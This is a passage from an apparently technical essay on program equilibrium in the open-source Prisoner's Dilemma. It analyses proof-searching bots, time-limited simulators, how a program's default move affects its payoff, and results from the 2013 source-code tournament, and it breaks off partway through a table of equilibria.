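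Duclaux and colleagues decided 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs, counting each program's match with its copy. For the other nine, they proved what happens if the certificate fits and what happens if it doesn't. All nine involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, which defect by default. If no certificate fits, DUPOC or CIMCIC gets 3 and its opponent gets -1. Duclaux and colleagues report this case by convention and check separately how the other case would change their results.

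### PrudentBot needs to prove that a search fails

Failure certificates were an obstacle even before anyone put limits on proofs. Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that cooperates with FairBot, their DUPOC without a length limit, but defects against a program that always cooperates. Their solution, PrudentBot, cooperates if two things hold:

- Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
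- A stronger system, PA+1, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. An unconditional cooperator fails the test with DefectBot because it cooperates even then, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

FairBot should pass that test, because it defects against DefectBot. But it defects only because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make Peano Arithmetic inconsistent. Peano Arithmetic can't rule that out, but PA+1 can, because its extra axiom is that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. PrudentBot and FairBot then cooperate by the same use of Löb's theorem as two FairBots, and so do two PrudentBots. If PrudentBot used Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it couldn't cooperate with its own copy.

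A program needs the test with a third program if it is to cooperate with FairBot but defect against the unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues prove that if a program's move depends only on what it can prove about its own match, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. Once such a program has proved that FairBot will cooperate with it, it cannot distinguish FairBot from a program that always cooperates. Telling them apart requires proving that FairBot defects against a defector, and therefore that FairBot's search for a proof of cooperation fails.

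A stronger proof system helps only up to a point. Barasz and colleagues describe a family of programs, WaitFairBot, numbered by K. PA+K is PA with K consistency axioms added in succession, and WaitFairBot cooperates only if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates. To prove that WaitFairBot cooperates, an opponent would have to prove that PA+K is consistent, which takes a stronger system than PA+K. Barasz and colleagues state, with only an outline of the proof, that any program of PrudentBot's general type that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough.

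Programs with budgets can't rely on a stronger system in the same way. Critch and colleagues asked whether a version of PrudentBot with limited computation exists, and Duclaux and colleagues constructed one that uses a single budget k for both tests. To cooperate with DUPOC(k), it needs a proof of at most k characters that DUPOC's search against DefectBot fails. This is again the bounded consistency problem. If such proofs don't fit within the budget, the program defects against all 14 opponents that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including DUPOC and its own copy. If they do fit, it cooperates with DUPOC, CIMCIC, its own copy and one of the simulation-based programs.

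Giving only the second test a much larger budget may solve this. Suppose the first test searches proofs of up to k characters and the second up to K, where K is large enough to hold a check of every string of up to k characters. DUPOC(k)'s search against DefectBot either fails or succeeds. If it fails, the check proves the failure within K characters. If it succeeds, the system is inconsistent and proves everything, including the sentence the second test looks for. The second test passes in both cases, and a short proof can establish this without determining which case holds. PrudentBot and DUPOC should then cooperate as they do without limits on proof length. This is a sketch rather than a published theorem, and since K is exponential in k, the second test would be far too slow to run as a plain search.

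### Simulation and proof are compatible

The ε-grounded FairBot is much easier to reason about. In his 2022 note, Oesterheld proves in four steps that it and DUPOC cooperate with each other.

1. If there is a proof that the bot cooperates with DUPOC, DUPOC finds it and cooperates.
2. If DUPOC cooperates with the bot, the bot cooperates with DUPOC, since it either cooperates outright or copies DUPOC's move.
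3. Together, these mean that a proof of the bot's cooperation would make the bot cooperate. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.
4. DUPOC finds the proof and cooperates, and so does the bot.

Both conditionals follow directly from the programs' code, and neither depends on a search failing. The second step also requires that the bot's outright move is to cooperate, because a bot that sometimes defected outright could defect while DUPOC cooperated.

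CIMCIC does not need Löb's theorem here. It looks for a proof that if it cooperates, the bot cooperates, and this is the second step with CIMCIC in DUPOC's place.

PrudentBot needs an adjustment because the bot occasionally cooperates with DefectBot. Oesterheld's version requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The bot does so with probability 1 - ε, so PrudentBot cooperates with it if θ is at most 1 - ε. With ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.95, PrudentBot defects and averages 0.3, while the bot averages -0.1. This second test needs no consistency axiom when the opponent is the bot. The bot defects against DefectBot because it runs DefectBot and gets defection as the output, and a proof can follow that computation.

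If ε is between 0 and 2/3 and θ is at most 1 - ε, any two of DUPOC, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the ε-grounded FairBot cooperate with each other. Oesterheld shows that each such pair is also a program equilibrium. The exact-copy program defects against all four. Oesterheld assumes that the programs can search for proofs of any length, and justifies this by citing Critch, who had already shown how to limit the search for DUPOC.

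The note does not cover CUPOD, but the result can be derived. CUPOD defects only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The bot cooperates outright with some positive probability, so a sound system can't prove that it defects for all random bits. CUPOD therefore cooperates at every budget, the bot copies it, and both get 2. The result would change if CUPOD instead looked for a proof that the bot defects with probability at least 1 - ε. Such a proof would make CUPOD defect, and the bot would then defect with probability exactly 1 - ε. By Löb's theorem, CUPOD would find the proof for large k and defect.

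### DUPOC against a simulator with a time limit

Oesterheld's theorem puts no limit on running time, but a bot with ε = 0.1 must run DUPOC's entire search 90% of the time. No published theorem appears to cover a simulator with a deadline, but a short derivation in the style of Oesterheld's proof gives the outcome.

The simulator runs DUPOC(k) on the simulator's own source code, copies the result if it arrives within L steps, and otherwise plays its default. DUPOC searches for a proof about the simulator instead of running it, so the two programs can't get stuck running each other. The proof system is sound, and L stays fixed while k may be as large as necessary.

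**The simulator cooperates on a timeout.** If DUPOC cooperates, so does the simulator, because it copies DUPOC's move if DUPOC finishes in time and cooperates by default otherwise. A proof that the simulator cooperates makes DUPOC cooperate, and therefore the simulator too. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that for large k there is a proof of at most k characters that the simulator cooperates. DUPOC finds it, and both programs get 2. The argument doesn't show whether the simulation times out, but the simulator cooperates either way.

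This simulator can lose if the budget k is too small for any proof but large enough for DUPOC's search to take more than L steps. DUPOC then checks every string, finds no proof and defects, which makes it a slow defector even though nobody designed it to be one. The simulator has already timed out and cooperated, so it gets -1 and DUPOC gets 3.

**The simulator defects on a timeout.** DUPOC's cooperation now implies the simulator's only if DUPOC finishes within L steps. If DUPOC's proof search takes longer, the simulator times out and defects. A sound system then can't prove that the simulator cooperates, so DUPOC's search eventually fails and DUPOC defects too. Both programs get 0, however large k is.

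DUPOC as Critch and colleagues wrote it would run past any practical time limit, because it tries more than 10³⁸ strings before reaching one long enough to state what it must prove. A DUPOC that tried a suitable proof first could finish in time, and both programs would then cooperate. But the proof would have to show that DUPOC finds it within L steps, since otherwise the simulator defects. The bounded Löb theorem limits the length of proofs, not the time needed to find them, so it does not guarantee that such a proof exists.

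The same reasoning covers CUPOD. If the simulator defects on a timeout, CUPOD's defection always leads to the simulator's defection, so by the bounded Löb theorem both defect for large k. If the simulator cooperates on a timeout and CUPOD's search runs past the time limit, the simulator cooperates. CUPOD then can't prove that the simulator defects, so it cooperates too.

For large k and a slow search, the simulator's default therefore decides the outcome, whichever default the proof-based program has. The simulator stops first, and its opponent has enough budget to take the simulator's default move into account. This fits the result for DUPOC and CUPOD with very different budgets.

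The table gives the payoffs for these matches. Each entry lists the payoff to the program in the first column, then the payoff to its opponent. K is a budget of at least 2ᵏ that is also large enough for the proofs involved.

| Program and its default | Opponent and its default | Payoffs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUPOC(k), defect | CUPOD(k), cooperate | 3, -1 | Every k |
| CIMCIC(k), defect | DIMDID(k), cooperate | 3, -1 | Every k |
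| DUPOC(K), defect | CUPOD(k), cooperate | 2, 2 | Derived above |
| DUPOC(k), defect | CUPOD(K), cooperate | 0, 0 | Derived above |
| CIMCIC(k), defect | CUPOD(k), cooperate | 3, -1 or 0, 0 or 2, 2 | Open |
| DUPOC(k), defect | CupodTrollBot(k), cooperate | 3, -1 or 2, 2 | Open; 2, 2 if a failure certificate fits |
| DUPOC(k), defect | PrudentBot(k), defect | 0, 0 or 2, 2 | Open; 2, 2 if a failure certificate fits |
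| DUPOC(k), defect | ε-grounded FairBot, none | 2, 2 | Large k |
| CUPOD(k), cooperate | ε-grounded FairBot, none | 2, 2 | Every k; derived above |
| DUPOC(k), defect | Timed simulator, cooperate | 2, 2 | Large k; derived above |
| DUPOC(k), defect | Timed simulator, defect | 0, 0 | Search outlasts the limit; derived above |
| CUPOD(k), cooperate | Timed simulator, cooperate | 2, 2 | Search outlasts the limit; derived above |
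| CUPOD(k), cooperate | Timed simulator, defect | 0, 0 | Large k; derived above |

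## Weighing mistaken cooperation against mistaken defection

Neither default does better in every match, so a designer has to consider how each mistake changes the program's payoff and how often it happens. A program that cooperates by default with a defector gets -1 instead of 0, so mistaken cooperation loses it P - S = 1. A program that defects by default on a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2, so mistaken defection gains it T - R = 1. On these payoffs alone, it seems every conditional cooperator should defect when in doubt.

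The count is wrong because it holds the opponent's move fixed. Duclaux and colleagues point out that switching programs in the program game can also change what the opponent does. Changing a single line, the default, can do the same. For example, if program A simulates its opponent and B does the same under a longer time limit, B copies A's default, so both get 0 if A defects and 2 if it cooperates. A therefore loses R - P = 2 by mistakenly defecting in this match, although it would have gained 1 by defecting against an opponent that cooperates regardless.

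### Three kinds of unsettled opponent

A small model shows when the loss outweighs the gain. It is a derivation, not a published result. It compares two programs that differ only in their last line. Both cooperate if they can show that the opponent cooperates, defect if they can show that it defects, and otherwise play their default. The default matters only against opponents that the analysis leaves unsettled, which fall into three groups:

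- A share a is responsive. These opponents cooperate if the default is to cooperate and defect if it is to defect, as B does.
- A share b always defects. The slow defector belongs here.
- A share c always cooperates, for example an unconditional cooperator buried in tangled code.

The shares add up to 1. A program that cooperates by default gets aR + bS + cR on average from these opponents, and one that defects by default gets aP + bP + cT. Cooperating is better if

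> a(R - P) > b(P - S) + c(T - R).

With the running payoffs this becomes 2a > b + c. Since b + c = 1 - a, cooperating by default is better if more than a third of the unsettled opponents are responsive. How the others divide into defectors and cooperators doesn't matter, because cooperating with either kind earns 1 less than defecting.

If 60% of opponents are responsive, 20% always defect and 20% always cooperate, the cooperative default averages a payoff of 1.4 and the defecting one 0.6. Unconditional cooperators count against cooperating because they cooperate whatever the program does, so it gains nothing by cooperating with them.

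The responsive share includes only opponents that can determine what the default is and that the program will use it. An opponent that would return cooperation, but cannot verify within its budget that the program's search will fail, may defect under either default, in which case it counts toward b.

### When one mistake outweighs the other

In the running example, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the threshold is 1/3. If cooperating raised the other player's payoff by 11 instead, the threshold would fall to 1/11. With other payoffs, the make-up of the unresponsive group also matters.

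| T, R, P, S | Gain per responsive opponent | Loss per defector | Loss per unconditional cooperator | Responsive share needed if all others defect | Responsive share needed if all others cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0, -1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 11, 10, 0, -1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 10, 2, 0, -1 | 2 | 1 | 8 | 33% | 80% |
| 3, 2, 0, -10 | 2 | 10 | 1 | 83% | 33% |

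In the last row, mistaken cooperation outweighs mistaken defection. The cooperative program loses 10 to each defector, which cancels its gain from five responsive opponents. With the same 60%, 20% and 20% as before, defaulting to cooperation now averages -0.4, while defaulting to defection still averages 0.6. A designer who faces a large loss from being exploited needs to know b accurately, since a few percentage points can reverse the answer.

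In the row with T = 10, cooperating by default requires a high responsive share only if many of the other opponents cooperate whatever happens, because the program then gives up a large payoff by not defecting on them.

### Cooperating with probability q

A program could also cooperate with some probability q when its analysis fails. With the running payoffs, a program gets 3 times the probability that its opponent cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates itself. Let r(q) be the probability that a responsive opponent cooperates with a program whose default is q. The average payoff from unsettled opponents is then

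> V(q) = 3[a × r(q) + c] - q.

If responsive opponents match q, then r(q) = q and V(q) = 3c + (3a - 1)q. V is linear in q, so the best q is 1 if a is above 1/3 and 0 if a is below 1/3. A mixed default does worse than the better pure one unless a is exactly 1/3, in which case all defaults do equally well.

If generous opponents cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise match q, full cooperation is best only if a(1 - ε) is above 1/3. If every unsettled opponent is of this kind, the condition becomes ε < 2/3, the same bound as for the ε-grounded FairBot.

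The straight line comes from the running payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and responsive opponents that also cooperate with probability q but randomize independently, the payoff curve bends downward, and a mixed default can be best. If 40% of unsettled opponents are responsive and the rest defect, always cooperating averages 1.2, always defecting averages 1, and cooperating three times out of four averages 1.225. This small gain disappears if the opponent's random choice coincides with the program's own, because the two then always make the same move.

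Responsive opponents may instead require a minimum probability of cooperation. Suppose they cooperate fully if q is at least 0.8 and defect otherwise, and the shares are again 60%, 20% and 20%. The program then averages 1.6 if it cooperates with probability 0.8, 1.4 if it always cooperates and 0.6 if it always defects. Cooperating more than the minimum lowers its payoff without changing any opponent's move. In general, meeting a minimum of m beats defecting if 3a > m, so a low minimum makes some cooperation worthwhile even when few opponents are responsive.

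The probabilistic DUPOC of Critch and colleagues also requires its opponent to cooperate with some minimum probability, but once the opponent meets that minimum, it cooperates only with that same probability. Against opponents of this type with a common minimum m, the program does best to cooperate with probability m if a is above 1/3 and to defect otherwise. The threshold is the same as for a pure default.

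Two things weaken the case for aiming at a minimum. Opponents that accept 0.8 average 1.4 from the match, when full cooperation would give them 2, and their designers can raise the minimum. The program's designer also has to know what the minimum is. If opponents' minimums are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a program with default q satisfies a fraction q of them. Then r(q) = q, as with opponents that match, and a pure default is best again.

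### What a larger budget does to the shares

More analysis settles more opponents, but it can settle a larger share of some groups than of others. Suppose a program with a small budget leaves 60 opponents unsettled, of which 24 are responsive, 30 always defect and 6 always cooperate. Cooperating by default then earns 2 × 24 - 30 - 6 = 12 more points than defecting by default. If a larger budget settles 25 of the defectors and 5 of the cooperators, then 24 responsive opponents, 5 defectors and 1 cooperator remain, and the advantage of cooperating grows to 42 points. But if the larger budget instead settles 20 responsive opponents, 10 defectors and all 6 cooperators, then 4 responsive opponents and 20 defectors remain, and defecting by default is better by 12 points.

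Raising the proof budget could lower or raise the share of defectors among the opponents that remain undecided. It could lower the share because plain defectors are easy to settle. For example, CUPOD's move against DefectBot changes from cooperation to defection when its budget rises from ten characters to a billion. The share could rise where many programs cooperate in a way that a proof can capture and the remaining defectors were designed to be hard to read. A designer who measured the share at one budget therefore cannot assume that it holds at another.

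In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) provide some evidence about which programs are hard to analyze. They gave language models the Python code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each one would cooperate in all ten rounds with an unconditional cooperator. Every model tested both ways was more accurate when it reasoned step by step than when it answered immediately. The largest improvement was from 40.2% correct, which is worse than a coin toss, to 79.7%. The most accurate model got 88% right. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably classify more of the programs correctly.

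The models made significantly more mistakes on strategies that choose at random than on deterministic ones. That counts against a mixed default, because a program that randomizes may be harder for responsive opponents to predict. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string had only a minor effect on average, though one model that answered at once fell from 68.5% to 49.8%. So superficial obfuscation probably won't hide a defector from a strong analyst for long. The experiment is weaker evidence about code written to mislead. Its models also always gave an answer, so programs they could not work out were counted as errors rather than as undecided.

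### What a known default does to the shares

Designers can read a program's default before they write their own programs. If the default is to cooperate, a designer who submits a slow defector gets 3, while one who submits a responsive program gets 2. Some who would have written responsive programs will therefore write slow or unreadable defectors, which moves opponents from a to b. If 60% of opponents are responsive at the start, the cooperative default does better until that share falls to a third, a loss of 44% of the responsive opponents.

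A defecting default has the opposite effect. It gives slow defectors no reward and gives the designers of unreadable cooperators a reason to make them readable, which takes those programs out of the unsettled group. The losses from a defecting default therefore shrink over time if designers can rewrite their programs.

The more common a cooperative default is, the more it attracts defectors. Suppose a share x of programs cooperate by default and the rest defect by default, and all of them cooperate with a program whose cooperation they can verify. A readable conditional cooperator gets 2 from everyone. A slow defector gets 3 from the programs that cooperate by default and 0 from the others, or 3x on average, so it does better only if x is above 2/3. A cooperative default is therefore fairly safe until about two thirds of programs have it. This assumes that designers write for the whole population.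 A designer who knows that the opponent cooperates by default can write for that match alone and get 3 instead of 2 by defecting slowly, however rare the default is.

### What more analysis is worth

A program that guesses well has less reason to analyze its opponent. If a conditional cooperator could predict every opponent, it would get 2 from responsive opponents and unconditional cooperators and 0 from defectors. The table shows how much less it gets on average with each default when it cannot predict its opponent.

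| Responsive, always defect, always cooperate | Loss from cooperating by default | Loss from defecting by default |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.2 | 1 |
| 35%, 50%, 15% | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| 20%, 70%, 10% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10%, 40%, 50% | 0.4 | -0.3 |

In the first row, even a perfect analysis is worth only 0.2 per match to a program that cooperates by default. It is worth 1 to a program that defects by default, but that program could gain 0.8 of that by switching its default to cooperation, a one-line change that takes no computation. Analysis is worth more in the second row, where the two defaults do almost equally well and either one is often wrong. Its value is negative in the last row because a program that learned more would start to cooperate with the many unconditional cooperators it now defects against.

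The default also determines which discoveries are useful. A program that cooperates by default gains 1 for each defector it identifies and nothing for each cooperator, since it would have cooperated anyway. A program that defects by default gains 2 for each responsive opponent whose cooperation it can verify and nothing for each defector. However, CUPOD, which cooperates by default and searches only for proofs of defection, defects against another CUPOD when both have large budgets. Searching for a proof of cooperation first avoids this, by the same theorem that lets two DUPOCs cooperate.

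### When analysis has a price

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can give up some payoff to learn the other's move in advance. It defines the value of this information as the average payoff of a player who always knows the other's move, minus the best average payoff available without knowing it. Applied directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the formula gives zero, since a player who treats the opponent's move as fixed should defect whatever it is. In the program game, opponents read what the program does with its findings and respond, which is why analysis has value and why mistaken defection lowers the program's payoff.

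Their main example is a game in which information is useful in itself. Alice can let an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If Bobble has told the assistant to cooperate, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses everything. Alice can simulate the assistant first for $7,000. If this option didn't exist, she would keep her money in the bank. Because it does, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble defects 7% of the time, and Alice simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without checking.

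A simulation costs Alice $7,000 and saves her $100,000 in 7% of cases, so she averages $16,250 whether or not she runs it. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating and averages the same from defecting, which brings in $150,000 one time in six.

If the price of simulation fell to $1,000, Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent, but Bobble would defect only 1% of the time. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if a player simulates only some of the time in equilibrium, the information is worth exactly what it costs. For the three-share model, this suggests that b depends on the price of analysis, because cheaper analysis discourages defectors until checking is worth no more than it costs. Kovařík and colleagues also give games in which cheap simulation hurts both players. In one, a partner who could predict the other's password would steal the profits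 of their joint business, so the other never agrees to start it.

*When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) similarly reports that, in repeated games where each check reduces a player's payoff, a strategy that checks its partner only occasionally after building up enough trust can do better than tit for tat. A program in a single match has no record of past cooperation to rely on, but it could still analyze some opponents less thoroughly than others.

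Another way to penalize analysis is to discount payoffs by running time. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps the player's own program takes and δ is slightly below 1 (he suggests about 1 - 10⁻¹²). His Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. None is negative, which matters because discounting a negative payoff would reward a program for being slow.

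At that rate, a billion steps reduce a program's payoff by 0.1%, and a trillion steps reduce it by 63%. Checking all 10²⁰ strings of ten characters would reduce any payoff to practically nothing, while a program that defects at once gets at least 1. A longer analysis that would raise the payoff from 1 to 3 is worth doing if it takes fewer than about 1.1 trillion steps.

Discounting payoffs for running time can deter slow defectors, but a time limit long enough to do so also lowers the simulator's payoff against its own copy. Suppose a simulator cooperates when it times out after L steps, and each simulated step counts as one step of running time. A slow defector gets 4δᴸ from it, and a program that cooperates at once gets 3. Slow defection is worse than cooperating at once when δᴸ is below 3/4, which requires a limit of about 288 billion steps. But two copies of the simulator also run to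 the limit, so each gets only about 2.25, where instant cooperation would give them 3. With a limit of a million steps, the slow defector loses only one millionth of its payoff, which is too little to deter it.

### What the model leaves out

Some opponents cooperate with a program that defects by default and defect on one that cooperates by default. DBot, for example, does this based on how the program treats a defector it can't predict, so against DBot, cooperating by default gets -1 and defecting by default gets 3. If a share d of the opponents the program can't predict behave this way, cooperating by default is better only if a > 1/3 + d. The model also assumes that the default doesn't change which opponents the program can predict, but an opponent whose move depends on the default may be easy to predict under one default and hard to predict under the other.

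The default need not be the same for every unsettled opponent. A program might treat an opponent that used up the time limit as more likely to defect than one with short code that merely lacks a proof. Duclaux and colleagues study programs that act on partial evidence in roughly this way. Such a program assigns probabilities to the programs it might be facing, and cooperates if those with which it would cooperate have a combined probability of at least α, called the caution parameter. If those programs are all responsive, the three-share model gives an α of 1/3 for the running payoffs. However, opponents can read this finer rule too, and a defector can be written in a form that leads the program to cooperate.

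The model measures only the program's own average payoff. A designer who cared equally about both players would always cooperate by default, because each act of cooperation adds 2 to the total under the running payoffs. A designer who cared only about the worst case would always defect, because the payoff from defecting is never less than 0.

Two further assumptions are that the program's conclusions about settled opponents are correct, and that the code it reads is the code the opponent runs. A learned predictor can be wrong about an opponent, and Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change its code after sharing it.

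Finally, the shares may not settle down. *Algorithmic Rationality* (Halpern and Pass, 2014) shows that a game may have no Nash equilibrium when computation reduces players' payoffs, although it also gives conditions under which one exists. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, for example, the only equilibrium has both players choosing at random, but if randomizing reduces a player's payoff more than playing a fixed move does, each player would rather play a fixed move. If analysis reduces payoffs, programs could likewise keep adjusting to one another, with the best default changing as they do. The mixes of opponents observed in tournaments are therefore a better guide to a, b and c than reasoning about what designers ought to submit.

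## What tournaments and simulated populations show

LessWrong, which also hosted the 2014 tournament, held a prisoner's dilemma tournament in 2013 for programs that read each other's source code. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Mennen, 2013) lists the scores of the 21 entries, and participants explained in the post's comments what many of the programs did.

Each entry was a Scheme function that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every entry played each of the other 20 once and did not play itself. A player got 3 for defecting on a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Mutual cooperation is worth only 1 more than mutual defection, so in the three-share model a program should cooperate by default only if more than half of its unsettled opponents are responsive. One participant's unfinished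 entry would have used the same threshold, cooperating if it estimated at least a 1/2 probability that its own move could affect its opponent's.

### Random players won, but mostly by luck

The top three entries scored 39, 38 and 36 points. All three ignored the opponent's code and chose at random. The winner defected 80% of the time, and the other two did so half the time.

Each pair played only one match, so chance had a large effect. Three entries that cooperated with everyone scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader then ran the tournament another 100 times and posted the average scores, and the entries finished in a different order.

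| Entry | Original score | Average of 100 reruns | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 | Cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators; otherwise waited nine seconds and defected |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 | Simulated its opponent, but defected in every match of the original run |
| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 | Defected at random 80% of the time |
| BloodyShrimp | 34 | 34.4 | Simulated its opponent and checked whether the length of the opponent's code changed |
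| THE BLACK KNIGHT | 36 | 32.5 | Tossed a coin |
| rpglover64 | 38 | 32.0 | Tossed a coin |
| Three unconditional cooperators | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each | Cooperated |

Quinn's entry, which defected after a delay, had the best average. Quinn explained that a program that ran this entry twice would use up its ten seconds. Such a program would probably have defected anyway, so the delay left Quinn's payoff at 1 and cut the opponent's from 1 to 0. This happened to HonoreDB's entry, which ran its opponent twice and had no timer.

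Several other simulating entries had timers and defected when the time ran out. This was the right default against Quinn's program, since a simulator that cooperated on a timeout would have scored 0 and Quinn 3.

One participant described a program, never entered, whose response to a timeout would depend on which test timed out. It would first run the opponent against a short program that always defects, and defect if that took too long, because an opponent that was not stalling should finish such a simple case quickly. It would then run the opponent against a program that simulates its opponent and copies the result. If that timed out, it might cooperate, since two copying programs can take a long time to finish even when both would cooperate. A defector could exploit this rule by stalling only in the second test.

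### How many entries were responsive

The published averages from the reruns allow a rough estimate of how many opponents changed their move in response to what a program does. A program that always defects gets 1 point from every opponent and 2 more from each one that cooperates. The entry by selbram averaged 36.15 points over 20 matches, or 1.81 per match. If it defected throughout, its opponents cooperated about 40% of the time. An unconditional cooperator gets 2 points from each opponent that cooperates and nothing from the rest, so an average of 26.1 means its opponents cooperated about 65% of the time.

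The difference, about 25 percentage points, is the net share of opponents that treated a cooperator better than a defector. It is well below the one half needed for cooperating to do as well as defecting under these payoffs, and also below the one third needed under the running payoffs. So always defecting averaged 0.5 more per match than always cooperating.

The estimate is imperfect because it covers all opponents, not just those a good analysis could not predict, and because it measures responses to a fixed move instead of a default. Also, selbram's entry was not a plain defector, though a participant checked the programs that cooperated with it and found that all but two would always have cooperated with a plain defector too.

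A more serious problem is that 21 entries written by hobbyists for one tournament are weak evidence of what designers would submit after seeing the results. Several participants blamed the unfamiliar programming language for the number of very simple programs. A commenter predicted that the random players would do badly in a second tournament, because a program can easily recognize them and defect. Only the top scorer won the prize of half a bitcoin, which gave entrants a reason to lower rivals' scores, as Quinn did, and to choose high-variance strategies.

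### When the organizer sets the default

Some entries had no default move for when they could not predict their opponent. The program by nshepperd was meant to cooperate with opponents that would cooperate in return, but it crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that itself ran other code, and the payoffs were then set by the tournament rules.

Under Mennen's rule, a program that crashed, timed out or returned anything other than C or D scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if the program had defected. The table compares this rule with two alternatives, using the 2013 payoffs. Each cell lists the payoff of the program that failed to answer first, followed by its opponent's.

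| Rule | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| The 2013 rule | 2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| No answer counts as defection | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Both players get -1 | -1, -1 | -1, -1 |

Under the 2013 rule, a program always scores 1 point less if it hangs than if it defects, and its opponent scores the same either way. Nobody gains by threatening to hang, because the opponent should respond as it would to a threat of defection. Mennen also wanted to remove any reward for tricking an opponent into hanging, but a participant objected that a defector still gains relative to a rival that hangs, because the rival gets 0 instead of 1. Mennen expected this effect to be small with many entries.

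After the tournament, a commenter on *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* suggested the third rule, with a payoff of -1 for both. Quinn's delay would then have backfired against any opponent that ran out of time. But under that rule, a program that hangs because of a bug would also hurt opponents that did nothing wrong.

Another participant had proposed the second rule, that anything other than cooperation should count as defection. A software package for running tournaments between Python programs uses this rule. Each match lasts about 100 rounds, and a program can see the earlier moves as well as run its opponent. A program that has returned nothing when its time runs out defects. This is the organizer's default, and a designer can override it by attaching a second program that takes over after a timeout. The package's own example attaches an unconditional cooperator to a program that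 mirrors its opponent. Without the cooperator, two copies of the mirroring program would run each other until time ran out and then defect.

Cooperating on a timeout is riskier if a program that returns no move is counted as defecting. An endless loop then gets 3 from a simulator that cooperates when time runs out, and the loop's author need not know the time limit. Under the 2013 rule the same loop gets only 2, no more than it would get by cooperating, so an exploiter has to return a defection before its own ten seconds are up.

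That restriction does not stop slow defectors, because they answer in time. A faulty timer can also change the result, as it did in the 2014 tournament.

### Eight programs against each other

Duclaux and colleagues avoid both luck and timeouts by proving the result of every match. They chose eight programs, some of them transcribed from the 2013 tournament. Besides DUPOC, CUPOD, DBot and OBot, the library contains:

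- CooperateBot and DefectBot, which always make the same move.
- TitForTatBot, the program that runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
- EBot, which defects if its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or, failing that, with a program that mirrors its opponent.

The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, using the running payoffs. The last column averages the row's payoffs against all eight programs, including the program's own copy. DUPOC and CUPOD have the same large budget.

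| | Cooperate | Defect | TitForTat | DBot | OBot | EBot | DUPOC | CUPOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 | 2 | -1 | 2 | 2 | 0.875 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **TitForTatBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | -1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.625 |
| **DBot** | 3 | -1 | -1 | 0 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 2 | 0 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.375 |
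| **EBot** | 3 | 0 | -1 | 3 | -1 | 2 | -1 | 2 | 0.875 |
| **DUPOC** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.875 |
| **CUPOD** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | -1 | 0 | 0.875 |

DUPOC averages 1.875 and CUPOD 0.875, a difference of 8 points over the eight matches. Six of these points come from the matches against DUPOC and CUPOD. The other two come from the matches against DBot and EBot and depend on the open question about proof length. If failure certificates fit within the budget, DUPOC cooperates with both programs and its average falls to 1.625, the same as TitForTatBot's. DUPOC and CUPOD would then get the same payoff against each of the six programs that do not search for proofs.

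The difference of 1 does not isolate the value of defecting by default, because DUPOC and CUPOD also search for different proofs. Changing only DUPOC's last line, from defection to cooperation, would make it cooperate whether or not its search succeeded, like CooperateBot. The default decides five of DUPOC's matches, those against DefectBot, DBot, OBot, EBot and CUPOD. DUPOC gets 9 points from them and CooperateBot gets 1. The change helps only against OBot, which responds by cooperating. It hurts against DBot and EBot, which defect against programs that cooperate with DefectBot.

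A stronger rival for DUPOC would search for a proof that the opponent cooperates, then for a proof that it defects, and cooperate if both searches failed. The library contains no such program. It also contains no slow defectors and no cooperators with unreadable code, the opponents that make it hard to choose a default.

### Which mixtures are equilibria

An average over the library treats all eight programs as equally common, but designers would avoid the ones that do badly. Duclaux and colleagues therefore computed the equilibria of the game in which each player picks one of the eight programs, possibly at random. They found 21 extreme equilibria, from which all the others can be formed by mixing. These fall into three groups.

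| Group | Mixtures that either player may use | Number of extreme equilibria | Probability of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
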